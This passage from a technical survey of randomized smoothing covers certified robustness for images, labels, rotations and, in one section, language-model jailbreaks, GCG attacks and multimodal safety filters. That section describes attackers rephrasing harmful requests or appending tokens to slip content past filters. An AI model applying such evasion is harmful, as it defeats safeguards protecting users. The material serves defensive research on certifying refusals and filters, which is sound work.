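|---|---|---|---|---|---|
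| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun, Mao and Vechev report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which equal 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

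A fixed σ of 0.5 still does better than the dual method on ImageNet at every radius up to 1.5, even without fine-tuning, and a fixed σ of 1 does better at 2. A single suitable σ is therefore the better choice when the attack size is known in advance. The dual method is useful for getting reasonable certificates over the whole range, since it is at most about 4 points worse than σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.5 and still certifies some images beyond that. It does worse at radius 2 partly because an image assigned σ = 0.5 cannot have a certified radius above about 1.6.

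Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies took 22.58 seconds, 60% longer than the 14.07 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Multiscale took 20.21 seconds on average and up to 42.21. Preparing the training targets takes more computation, and for ImageNet it used 128 graphics cards for 42 hours. More noise levels don't necessarily improve accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 test without fine-tuning, adding σ = 0.75 to the three standard levels lowered certified accuracy at every radius, presumably because the first network's choice became harder to make and certify.

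### Average certified radius

Researchers often summarise a certified accuracy curve by the average certified radius, which is the mean of R over the test images, counting misclassified images as 0. It equals the area under the curve. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao, Müller and Vechev, 2025) criticises this practice.

The average certified radius can be high for a useless classifier. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10% of them, and with 100,000 noisy copies CERTIFY gives each of those a radius of 3.81σ. The average is 0.38σ, which is 0.76 at σ = 2. The best average that Mohapatra and colleagues measured for their trained CIFAR-10 classifiers was 0.51. Increasing σ raises the constant classifier's average without limit.

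The second problem, which affects real classifiers, is that the average rewards small improvements on easy images, because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1. Raising an image's p from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to its radius, as much as raising p from 50% to about 78%. A training method can therefore improve the average by concentrating on images the classifier already handles well and neglecting the hard ones. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, with σ stated for each classifier, reveals this.

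### Networks with a built-in limit

Averaging over noise limits how quickly a smoothed classifier's output can change. A Lipschitz network is designed to have such a limit. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance s changes the output by at most Ks. If a K-Lipschitz two-class network uses the sign of its output F(x) as the label, no perturbation shorter than |F(x)|/K can change the label. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network and no sampling. Smoothing relies on the same property, since σΦ⁻¹(p) is a 1-Lipschitz function of the image.

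It is hard to make K small without making the network too simple. Multiplying the layers' separate limits usually gives a huge overestimate. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect their input without changing any length, so a stack of them is exactly 1-Lipschitz. But keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and until recently most networks built this way were small and did poorly on ImageNet.

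In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to 2 billion parameters. At each training step, they multiplied each orthogonal matrix by exp(A), where A is antisymmetric, which gives another orthogonal matrix. Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but the steps in a large network are small, so the first three to five terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, they replaced each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

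LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may also flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

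The table compares ImageNet classifiers at radius 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Network runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| Smoothing with noise training (2019) | 57% | 37% | about 100,000 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (2022) | 77.1% | 54.3% | about 10,000 |

LipNeXt improved on the 14.2% of the best earlier Lipschitz network in its comparison, but it remains well behind a smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. With synthetic training images, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at radius 0.42, while the diffusion method with a fine-tuned classifier reaches 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. Training a Lipschitz network for a large radius also lowers its accuracy at small ones. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet models for radii of 0.14 and 1, and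 without attack the first had an accuracy of 57.0% and the second 41.0%.

Larger models may narrow the gap. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But on the full dataset, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 1.3 points. Training the larger model took about 18 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 graphics cards, though smoothing can also use existing networks.

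Dhar, Xia and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) by putting random noise inside a Lipschitz network. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1. Both figures are below those of the diffusion method, which their main comparison omits. The comparison also seems to understate ordinary smoothing by listing its results at half their true radius. For σ = 0.5, it gives 36.8% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported 37% at radius 1.

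The certificate from a Lipschitz network has no failure probability. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance would take far more noisy copies. The second point is overstated, because reducing the failure probability α from 0.001 to 0.000002 requires only about twice as many copies for the same maximum radius.

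Their objection to the amount of computation smoothing requires is stronger. A Lipschitz network can certify every image it classifies with almost no extra computation, while most studies of smoothing on ImageNet certify only 500 or 1,000 test images. With 500 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so differences of a point or two between smoothing methods mean little.

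## Other noise distributions and other kinds of perturbation

Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball, but an attacker may instead overwrite a few pixels, swap words in a sentence or tamper with training data. The proof of the certified radius extends to these cases, because only the formula for the density ratio depends on the noise being Gaussian. One chooses a rule for turning any input x into random noisy copies, then finds the worst base classifier as before. For a perturbed input x′, this classifier gives class A to the copies with the lowest ratio of probability under x′ to probability under x, until they make up a share p of the copies of x. The certificate covers every x′ for which A still gets more than half the votes.

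*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) made this practical by grouping copies with the same ratio into regions. Only each region's total probability matters, so a computer can go through the regions in order even when f is a deep network.

The choice of noise determines the shape of the certified set. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the smallest share depends only on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If the noise replaces entries at random, the smallest share depends only on how many entries the attacker changed. If the noise rotates the image, the certificate covers rotations.

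### ℓ1 certificates from uniform and Laplace noise

Suppose the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −w and w. The noisy copies of x fill a cube of side 2w evenly, and those of x + δ fill the same cube shifted by δ. The ratio is 0 in the part of the first cube outside the second, and 1 where the two overlap. The worst f therefore assigns A to that outside part first, and then to as much of the overlap as p requires. If a fraction u of the first cube lies outside the second, A keeps at least p − u of the votes.

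For changes smaller than 2w, the overlap takes up a fraction (1 − |δ₁|/2w) · … · (1 − |δ_d|/2w) of the cube, which is at least 1 − ‖δ‖₁/2w. So u is at most ‖δ‖₁/2w, and A keeps its majority whenever

‖δ‖₁ < w(2p − 1).

The bound on u is exact if δ changes a single coordinate, so p alone cannot give a larger ℓ1 radius.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, give a formula that covers several kinds of noise. If the noise coordinates are independent and each has a density e^(−φ) with φ convex and symmetric about 0, the ℓ1 radius is the value that the noise in one coordinate stays below with probability p. For Gaussian noise this is σΦ⁻¹(p) again. For Laplace noise, with density proportional to e^(−|u|/b), it is b·ln(1/(2(1 − p))). The table compares the radii for noise with the same standard deviation σ.

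| p | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35σ | 0.25σ | 0.16σ |
| 0.9 | 1.39σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ |
| 0.99 | 1.70σ | 2.33σ | 2.77σ |
| 0.999 | 1.73σ | 3.09σ | 4.39σ |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the majority is moderate, but its radius never exceeds w, or 1.73σ, so Laplace noise is better when the vote is nearly unanimous. Uniform noise did better in practice because increasing w raises this limit. On ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 4, Yang and colleagues certified 25% of images with uniform noise and 14% with Laplace noise. With stability training, which also teaches the network to give the same output for clean and noisy copies of an image, they certified 39% using uniform noise.

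Yang and colleagues also argue for cubes on theoretical grounds. By their criterion, the best noise for a norm has equal-density contours shaped like the norm's "Wulff crystal", a term from the physics of crystal growth. This shape is a sphere for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ1.

An ℓ1 radius of 4 allows a total change of 1,020 levels, which could mean changing four colour values by 255 levels each or 1,020 values by one level each. The panda perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 590, so it is far outside this radius.

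### A deterministic version

For ℓ1, the sampling can be removed altogether. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) draw a split point between 0 and 2w for each colour value, with w at least ½ in the simplest case. If the split point is below 1, it divides the range from 0 to 1 in two, and they replace the colour value with the midpoint of the piece containing it. For example, a split at 0.6 changes 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.8. If the split point is above 1, the value becomes ½, which carries no information about the original.

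When an attacker changes a value by |δᵢ|, its noisy version changes only if the split point falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2w. The probability that at least one noisy value changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/2w, so the certificate is the same as for uniform noise.

This argument holds even if the split points are not independent. Levine and Feizi therefore draw one random number and obtain every split point by adding a fixed offset to it, wrapping around at 2w. Image files store pixel values as whole levels, so the random number can be limited to 2w × 255 possible values, and the method can run f on all of them. At their largest noise level, w ≈ 6.06, this takes 3,091 runs. The vote shares are then exact, and the certificate has no failure probability. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.41 seconds, compared with 13.44 seconds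 for sampled uniform noise.

This shortcut does not work with ordinary uniform noise. If two coordinates always receive the same noise, the noisy copies of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) lie on two parallel lines. A classifier can separate these lines, so A's share can fall from 100% to 0% even though the ℓ1 distance between the two points is only 0.4.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best noise level for each ℓ1 radius. The first three rows come from Yang and colleagues, and the last from Levine and Feizi.

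| Noise | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| Uniform | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| Uniform, stability training | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| Deterministic splitting | 63% | 51% | 43% | 34% |

Exact vote counts explain most of the gain at moderate noise, but the representation matters more at heavy noise. With w ≈ 6.06, about 92% of colour values become ½, and f only has to learn to ignore that one value, whereas additive noise would scatter these uninformative values over a wide range. Levine and Feizi left open whether a similar method exists for other norms.

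### ℓ0 certificates for discrete data

Adding Gaussian noise to a word or a yes-or-no answer makes little sense, so Lee and colleagues keep each entry with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with another possible value chosen at random.

Suppose noise flips each entry in a list of yes-or-no values with probability 0.2, and an attacker changes two entries before the noise is added. The other entries have the same distribution with or without the attack, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio, and the length of the list does not matter. The possible noisy copies fall into three regions, according to whether zero, one or two of the attacked entries have their original value.

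| Original values in the copy | Probability under x | Probability under x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |

Suppose p = 0.98. The worst f returns A throughout the first two regions, which hold 0.96 of the copies of x and 0.36 of the copies of x′. To reach 0.98, it must also return A on 0.02 of the copies of x in the last region, which adds 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 under x′. A therefore keeps at least 68% of the votes, and the certificate covers any change to two entries. For three changes the same calculation gives 44%, which is below half, so the certified ℓ0 radius is 2.

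A Gaussian certificate would be weaker here. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.594 to an entry of 0 or 1 and rounding back to 0 or 1 also flips the entry 20% of the time. At p = 0.98 the Gaussian ℓ2 radius is 1.22, but a change to two entries has ℓ2 norm 1.41, so the formula certifies only one change. The discrete calculation does better because it uses the fact that f receives only the rounded values.

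On black-and-white handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues certified an accuracy of 92.1% for one changed pixel, 77.4% for two and 9.7% for seven. An exhaustive search showed that the true robust accuracy was 95.4% for one pixel and 92.6% for two, so the certificate already underestimates it considerably at two. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 53.8% for one changed colour value, 33.8% for three (one whole pixel) and 17.6% for seven. Gaussian noise gave 37.2% for one value and 13.8% for seven. Some attacks on high-resolution images change about 50 pixels, far more than these certificates cover.

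Masking hides entries instead of replacing them. Suppose each noisy copy shows k of N entries, chosen at random, and the attacker changes r. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, all the changed entries are hidden with probability

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

In the worst case, the attacker controls every copy that shows a changed entry, so A keeps at least p − (1 − ρ) of the votes. If copies show 10 of 100 entries and p = 0.95, the bound is 53% for five changes and 47% for six, so the certificate covers up to five. If copies show half the entries or more, masking cannot certify even one change, because the changed entry is visible in at least half of the copies.

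Deleting entries, such as words, and closing the gaps can also certify robustness to insertions, because a copy that omits an inserted word could also have come from the original text. Masking leaves the gaps in place, so one inserted word still shifts all the later ones and counts as many changes.

### Poisoned training labels

An attacker who can mislabel training examples, for instance by reporting spam as genuine email, can change what a classifier learns. To certify against this, Rosenfeld and colleagues treat the training labels as the input. The function f trains a classifier on those labels and then classifies one fixed test example. Smoothing flips each training label with probability c and takes a vote over the resulting classifiers. The KL bound then certifies the prediction against any r changed labels with

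r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2c)·ln((1 − c)/c)).

With c = 0.4 and p = 0.99, this covers 19 labels. The region-by-region calculation is slower but covers about twice as many. For c = 0.2 and p = 0.98, the formula covers one label and the calculation in the table above covers two.

Because training thousands of networks for each prediction would be impractical, Rosenfeld and colleagues fit a linear classifier by least squares, using image features from a network trained without the suspect labels. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the Chernoff bound gives an upper limit on how often random label flips change the result. Computing this limit requires no sampling, so the certificates have no failure probability.

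Their hardest test used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Without a defence, changing at most 23 training labels could alter the prediction for over 99% of test images. With c = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 changes for 81.3% of test images. With so little noise, the formula requires 1 − p to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which sampling could not establish. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training labels, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 changes.

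Each certificate holds even if the attacker corrupts different labels for each test example. But the guarantee covers only changes to the labels used to fit the linear layer, not added training images or tampering with the network that supplies the features.

### Rotations and blurs

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, so the result usually lies far outside any certified ℓ2 ball. In 2020, Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended smoothing to such transformations by randomising the transformation itself. Suppose the smoothed classifier rotates the image by a Gaussian angle with standard deviation σ before each vote. An attacker who rotates the image first only shifts the mean of that angle, so the Gaussian theorem applies in one dimension and certifies rotations up to σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 10° and p = 0.9, the limit is 12.8° in either direction.

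The proof assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the combined angle. On a pixel grid this is only approximately true, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and cuts off the corners. A sound certificate must also bound this error, for example by treating it as an extra ℓ2 perturbation.

A blur's variance can't be negative, so the noise must be one-sided. Applying two Gaussian blurs in succession adds their variances. Suppose each vote uses a Gaussian blur whose variance follows an exponential distribution with mean m. If the attacker adds a Gaussian blur of variance v, the total variance is never below v, and the probability density at each value above v is multiplied by e^(v/m). The recipe then gives A a share of at least 1 − (1 − p)e^(v/m), which is above ½ when v < m·ln(1/(2(1 − p))). For p = 0.9, this limit is about 1.61m.

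This certificate covers only further blurring of the image at which p was measured. If the attacker has already blurred the image that the defender receives, the defender needs to know whether the sharper original would have had the same label. Applying the recipe in that direction gives v < m·ln(2p), or only 0.59m for p = 0.9.

### Prompts to language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a jailbreak, an attacker phrases a harmful request, or adds text to it, so that the model complies instead of refusing. Discrete smoothing can certify a refusal against a limited number of token changes, but that number is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. "How do I pick a lock?" and "What is the way to open a door without its key?" mean much the same thing but share hardly any tokens, so a certificate for a few changes to one does not cover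 the other.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the general recipe to this problem. Its function f is the probability that the model does not output "sure", a common start to a compliant answer. If f can take any value between 0 and 1, the worst case is the fractional knapsack described earlier. If f can only be 0 or 1, each noisy prompt counts either fully for A or not at all, and solving the resulting 0–1 knapsack problem gives a better bound. The certificate covers every prompt within a chosen token distance, but a model could still comply without saying "sure".

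In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) mask tokens in the user's message but leave the system's instructions visible. They fine-tune the model on masked prompts and take a vote between refusing and complying. The proof compares prompts position by position, so it covers replaced tokens but not inserted ones. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens on prompts from GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find adversarial text.

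That radius does not follow from their proof. A single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies, so it could control 70% of the votes, and not even one change can be certified. The mistake is in the theorem statement, which requires a margin between the two classes of more than 1 − 2ρ, but the proof gives 2(1 − ρ). Even as stated, the theorem would certify at most 7 changed tokens with their 100,000 copies.

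With 10% of the tokens visible, the correct limit is 6 tokens, compared with a reported median of 28. At that setting, the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 67.9% when it saw 70% of the tokens. Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence cut the success rate of the GCG attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result does not depend on the theorem, but it supports the method only as an empirical defence, not as a certified one.

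### Safety filters for text and images

Some content is harmful only in combination, such as a hateful meme whose caption and picture are each harmless alone. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML 2026, certifies a filter for such pairs. The attacker may both append up to d tokens to the text and change the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to r. The certificate covers "unsafe" verdicts, so it limits an attacker's ability to get harmful content past the filter.

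Certifying against changes to both the text and the image requires a joint method, because a separate certificate for either one assumes that the other stays unchanged. The joint method adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces each token in the appended part with a random one 25% of the time. The two kinds of noise are independent, so the ratio for a noisy pair is the text ratio times the image ratio. The worst f ranks pairs by this product, and a one-dimensional search finds the cut-off that gives the share p.

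In tests with the filter LLaVA-Guard, the average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token. The average number of appended tokens covered was 3.07. Certificates for the image alone had an average radius of 3.99, and certificates for the text alone covered an average of 3.26 tokens. These averages come from 100 examples, selected from 400 because at least one method could certify them.

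The image radius is large mainly because the filter uses the low-threshold voting rule introduced with the radius proof, here with a threshold of 0.0046%. With σ = 1, an image that gets half the votes has a radius of 3.91 under this rule and zero under a majority vote.

If the attacker may change tokens anywhere in the text, the average falls to 0.33 tokens. Changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a filter should not be robust to all such edits. The certificate for appended tokens does not cover paraphrases, because they alter the original words. Certification is also slow, taking about 500 seconds per input on an H100 graphics card for the full range of text and image budgets.

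### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in free text, and two answers are rarely identical, so they can't be counted directly as votes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) adds a second model that labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless". For a robot, the second model could map each answer to one of a fixed list of actions, and for general questions it could group answers with the same meaning. The noise is added only to the image, so the Gaussian theorem certifies the majority label against ℓ2 changes to the image. The certificate holds for a fixed prompt, and changing even one word of the prompt requires a new certificate.

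They tested LLaVA 1.6 on harmful prompts with σ = 0.5 and up to 10,000 noisy copies. Sampling limits the radius to 1.60 with 10,000 copies and 0.75 with 100. In line with these limits, they report that the average radius with 100 copies was about half that with 10,000. Running 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 graphics cards, and running 1,000 took about 38 seconds. One of the prompts they plotted could not be certified because the model mostly gave harmful answers under noise.

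Seferis and colleagues also prove that the share of answers labelled "harmless" is a lower bound on the share that are harmless, as long as the labelling model is wrong less than half the time. The proof assumes that the model mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. If it instead labels 40% of harmful answers "harmless" but never mislabels a harmless one, then when 90% of answers are labelled "harmless", only 83% are. Without the assumption, the certificate still holds for the labels, because the labelling model can be treated as part of f.

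## What dimension does to the certificates

The panda attack changed every colour value by about one level. Attacks of this kind, limited in ℓ∞ norm, are the most common test of a defence, but Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls. To convert, note that if no value changes by more than a, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most a√d. An ℓ2 radius r therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of

r/√d.

For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change to every value of about 2.3 levels out of 255. For ImageNet, with d = 150,528, a radius of 1 covers a change of only about 0.7 of a level, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record. The table gives the ℓ2 radius needed to cover a given change to every value.

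| Images | d | 1 level | 2 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

The conversion is tolerable on CIFAR-10. The diffusion method with a fine-tuned classifier has a certified accuracy of 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least that share of images against changes of two levels. On ImageNet, two levels require a radius of about 3, where the best certified accuracy reported above is 23.4%. Certifying against eight levels, a common choice in attacks, would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same label.

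If p is all we know, the conversion gives the largest ℓ∞ radius we can certify. The worst-case half-space can face in any direction, including towards a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, and then a change of just over r/√d in every value is enough to cross its boundary.

### Changing the noise does not help

Uniform noise suits ℓ1 and random replacement suits ℓ0, but three papers from 2020 showed, each under different assumptions, that changing the noise does not remove the factor √d for ℓ∞. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other noise would give similar guarantees for other norms.

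In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) assume that the noise coordinates are independent and share a symmetric continuous distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the certificate uses only the class probabilities. Their proof uses a two-class base classifier that adds up all the values in the image and returns class A if the total is below a threshold, in effect classifying images by brightness.

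The noise changes the total by a random amount S, which has standard deviation σ√d. Let s be the distance from the total of x to the threshold, so that S is below s with probability p. An attacker who brightens every value by a raises the total by ad, and B wins once ad exceeds s. The certified ℓ∞ radius can therefore be at most s/d. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, gives

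1 − p = P(S ≥ s) ≤ dσ²/(2s²),

so s is at most σ√d/√(2(1 − p)). Dividing by d gives

ℓ∞ radius ≤ σ / (√(2(1 − p)) · √d).

As in the earlier argument about linear classifiers, the attacker's changes add up faster than the random ones. At p = 0.9 the limit is 2.24σ/√d, compared with 1.28σ/√d for Gaussian noise, so no other noise of this kind can improve on it by more than a factor of 1.75. Chebyshev's inequality is loose for p close to 1, but Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper limit for a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise. At p = 0.999 this limit is 3.4 times the Gaussian radius.

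The argument extends to the norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓm norm is (|δ₁|^m + … + |δ_d|^m)^(1/m), and for m above 2 the largest certifiable radius falls with the dimension d as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/m). At m = 2 the exponent is zero, so dimension has no effect.

Uniform noise gives a much smaller ℓ∞ radius. If every input value shifts by a, the cubes of side 2w that the noise covers around the original and shifted inputs overlap in only a fraction (1 − a/2w)^d of their volume, so the radius is below 2w/d however high p is. With w = 1 on ImageNet, that is less than 0.004 of a pixel level.

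These limits still depend on p, so a different noise shape could help by making images easier to classify. Kumar and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with several noise shapes and found that, at a fixed σ, the shape had almost no effect on p.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence and allow any distribution, as long as it is the same at every input. They require a guarantee for every base classifier: whenever the winner leads by more than a margin t, no ℓ∞ change up to a may alter the prediction. They then prove that the average variance of the noise per value is at least

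a²d(1 − t)/(800t²).

The guarantee can hold for every classifier only if the noise distributions around x and x + δ are hard to tell apart, so the noise must spread along δ over a distance comparable to the length of δ. An ℓ∞ cube has at least d/2 corners in perpendicular directions, each at least a√(d/2) from the centre. The noise must be wide in all these directions at once, and adding the squared widths by Pythagoras' theorem gives the bound. A further argument shows that the variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the individual values, so the noise cannot be concentrated in a few pixels.

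For a change of eight levels on ImageNet and a lead of 50 percentage points, the bound requires a standard deviation of at least 0.61, while Gaussian noise would need about 18. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the bound's constant, so much of this gap may come from the proof. But both figures grow as √d, and they conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal.

Heavy noise is not yet proof of a useless classifier, as Yang and colleagues point out. Their own theorem even allows the noise distribution to vary with the input, and it states usefulness as a condition. For some fixed s and ℓ, with s small compared with ℓ, it assumes that:

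- if any classifier gives a class at least ½ + s of the votes at x, the class keeps at least half within a distance r of x;
- for any two inputs at least a distance 1 apart, some classifier has vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them.

Together, these conditions mean that the noise turns distances between inputs into differences between probability distributions with little distortion. A result in geometry limits how well this can work for the ℓ∞ norm, so r is at most of order 1/√d. For ℓ1 and ℓ2, r cannot grow with d.

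Yang and colleagues' second condition is stronger for ℓ∞ than it looks, although they call it very mild. Changing a single colour value in an image from its minimum to its maximum moves the image an ℓ∞ distance of 1. The condition therefore requires that some classifier can detect, through the noise, a change to one of 150,528 values, which a classifier doesn't need to do to recognise a dog.

All three results also depend on the certificate using only class probabilities under one noise distribution. Such a certificate must hold for every classifier with those probabilities, including one that depends only on brightness. A network that recognises dogs uses more than brightness, and any measurement that ruled out the brightness-only classifier could allow a larger radius.

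### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

The limits on the radius are all proportional to σ, so they would not force the ℓ∞ radius to shrink as d grows if σ could grow with √d. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can, because large images are redundant. Suppose we double the height and width of an image, so that each pixel becomes a block of four. Averaging each block recovers the small image and halves the standard deviation of the noise. The larger image can therefore tolerate twice the σ at the same p, which doubles the ℓ2 radius and leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged.

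Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, with a separate network for each size. At σ = 0.12, the networks for larger images were so much more accurate under noise that the certified radius increased even in norms above ℓ2. But between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the typical ℓ2 radius hardly changed, so the radius in higher norms fell almost as fast as the conversion formula predicts. People use high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail, such as telling apart 1,000 classes, so not all the extra pixels are redundant.

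The comparison changes the task as well as the resolution, and it uses networks from 2019. Results from later classifiers support Cohen and colleagues' argument a little more. With diffusion denoising, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 was 54.3% on ImageNet, compared with 28.6% on CIFAR-10 in the tests reported earlier, although the ImageNet models were much larger. But keeping the ℓ∞ radius constant would require an ℓ2 radius seven times larger on ImageNet, because √d is seven times larger. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet, and smoothing certifies few ImageNet images at that radius.

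### Measuring under a second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* leaves the smoothed classifier unchanged but also measures how often f returns A under a second noise distribution. Suppose p = 0.9 under Gaussian noise of level σ. The worst-case half-space has its boundary 1.28σ from the input, so under noise of level 0.8σ it would return A 94.5% of the time. If f returns A 97% of the time there, f is not that half-space, and the worst classifier that fits both measurements gives a larger radius. Computing this radius requires solving for two thresholds instead of the one in the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

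In theory the gain can be very large. If f makes no errors inside a ball around x that contains a fixed share of the Gaussian noise, such as half, the paper proves an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. This corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ, which does not depend on d. With σ = 0.5, that is 2.6 levels.

This result requires replacing ordinary Gaussian smoothing noise with generalised Gaussian noise, whose vectors vary far more widely in length. The paper proves that growth in proportion to √d is impossible without this change.

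Sampling removes most of the advantage. Even if 50,000 copies from inside the ball all get the label A, f could still give another label on about 0.015% of the ball, and in the paper's simulations even such a small fraction quickly suppresses the growth with d. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for networks trained on noisy images, with the 2019 results of Cohen and colleagues in the last row.

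| Smoothing noise and certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Gaussian, one distribution | 47.0% | 33.2% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| Generalised Gaussian, two distributions | 48.4% | 35.3% | 18.7% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary Gaussian, one distribution | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

The second measurement helps at every radius, but makes up for only part of the loss caused by the generalised noise. The paper reports that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training does as well or slightly better. It suggests that training designed for the new certificate could change this, since existing training methods were all developed for the old one.

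Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, study how far extra measurements could improve certificates in principle. They compare the guaranteed vote share with A's lowest true share within a given distance of x. Suppose the noise is uniform inside a ball and f returns B only in a very thin cone with its tip at x. A's true share stays near 100% after a small shift. But most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so a small shift leaves little overlap between the old ball and the new one. A certificate based on p alone must allow for f returning B everywhere in the new ball outside the old one, so its guaranteed share tends to zero as d grows.

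They also prove that measurements under enough different noise distributions can bring the guarantee as close as desired to the true share. The proof divides the space into small cubes and measures f on each. Even two cubes per dimension would require about 10⁹²⁵ measurements for a CIFAR-10 image. If we already know that the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, two measurements are enough to find its angle. Ettedgui and colleagues leave computing a certificate for real networks as an open problem.

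Better information about f could improve the ℓ∞ certificate more than the ℓ2 one. Cohen and colleagues used an attack to show that, for about half of their ImageNet images, no proof could more than double the certified ℓ2 radius. But the perturbations they found need not be spread evenly over all input values, and an uneven perturbation has a larger ℓ∞ norm than the conversion assumes. The true ℓ∞ radius could therefore be many times r/√d.

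### Smoothing parts of the image

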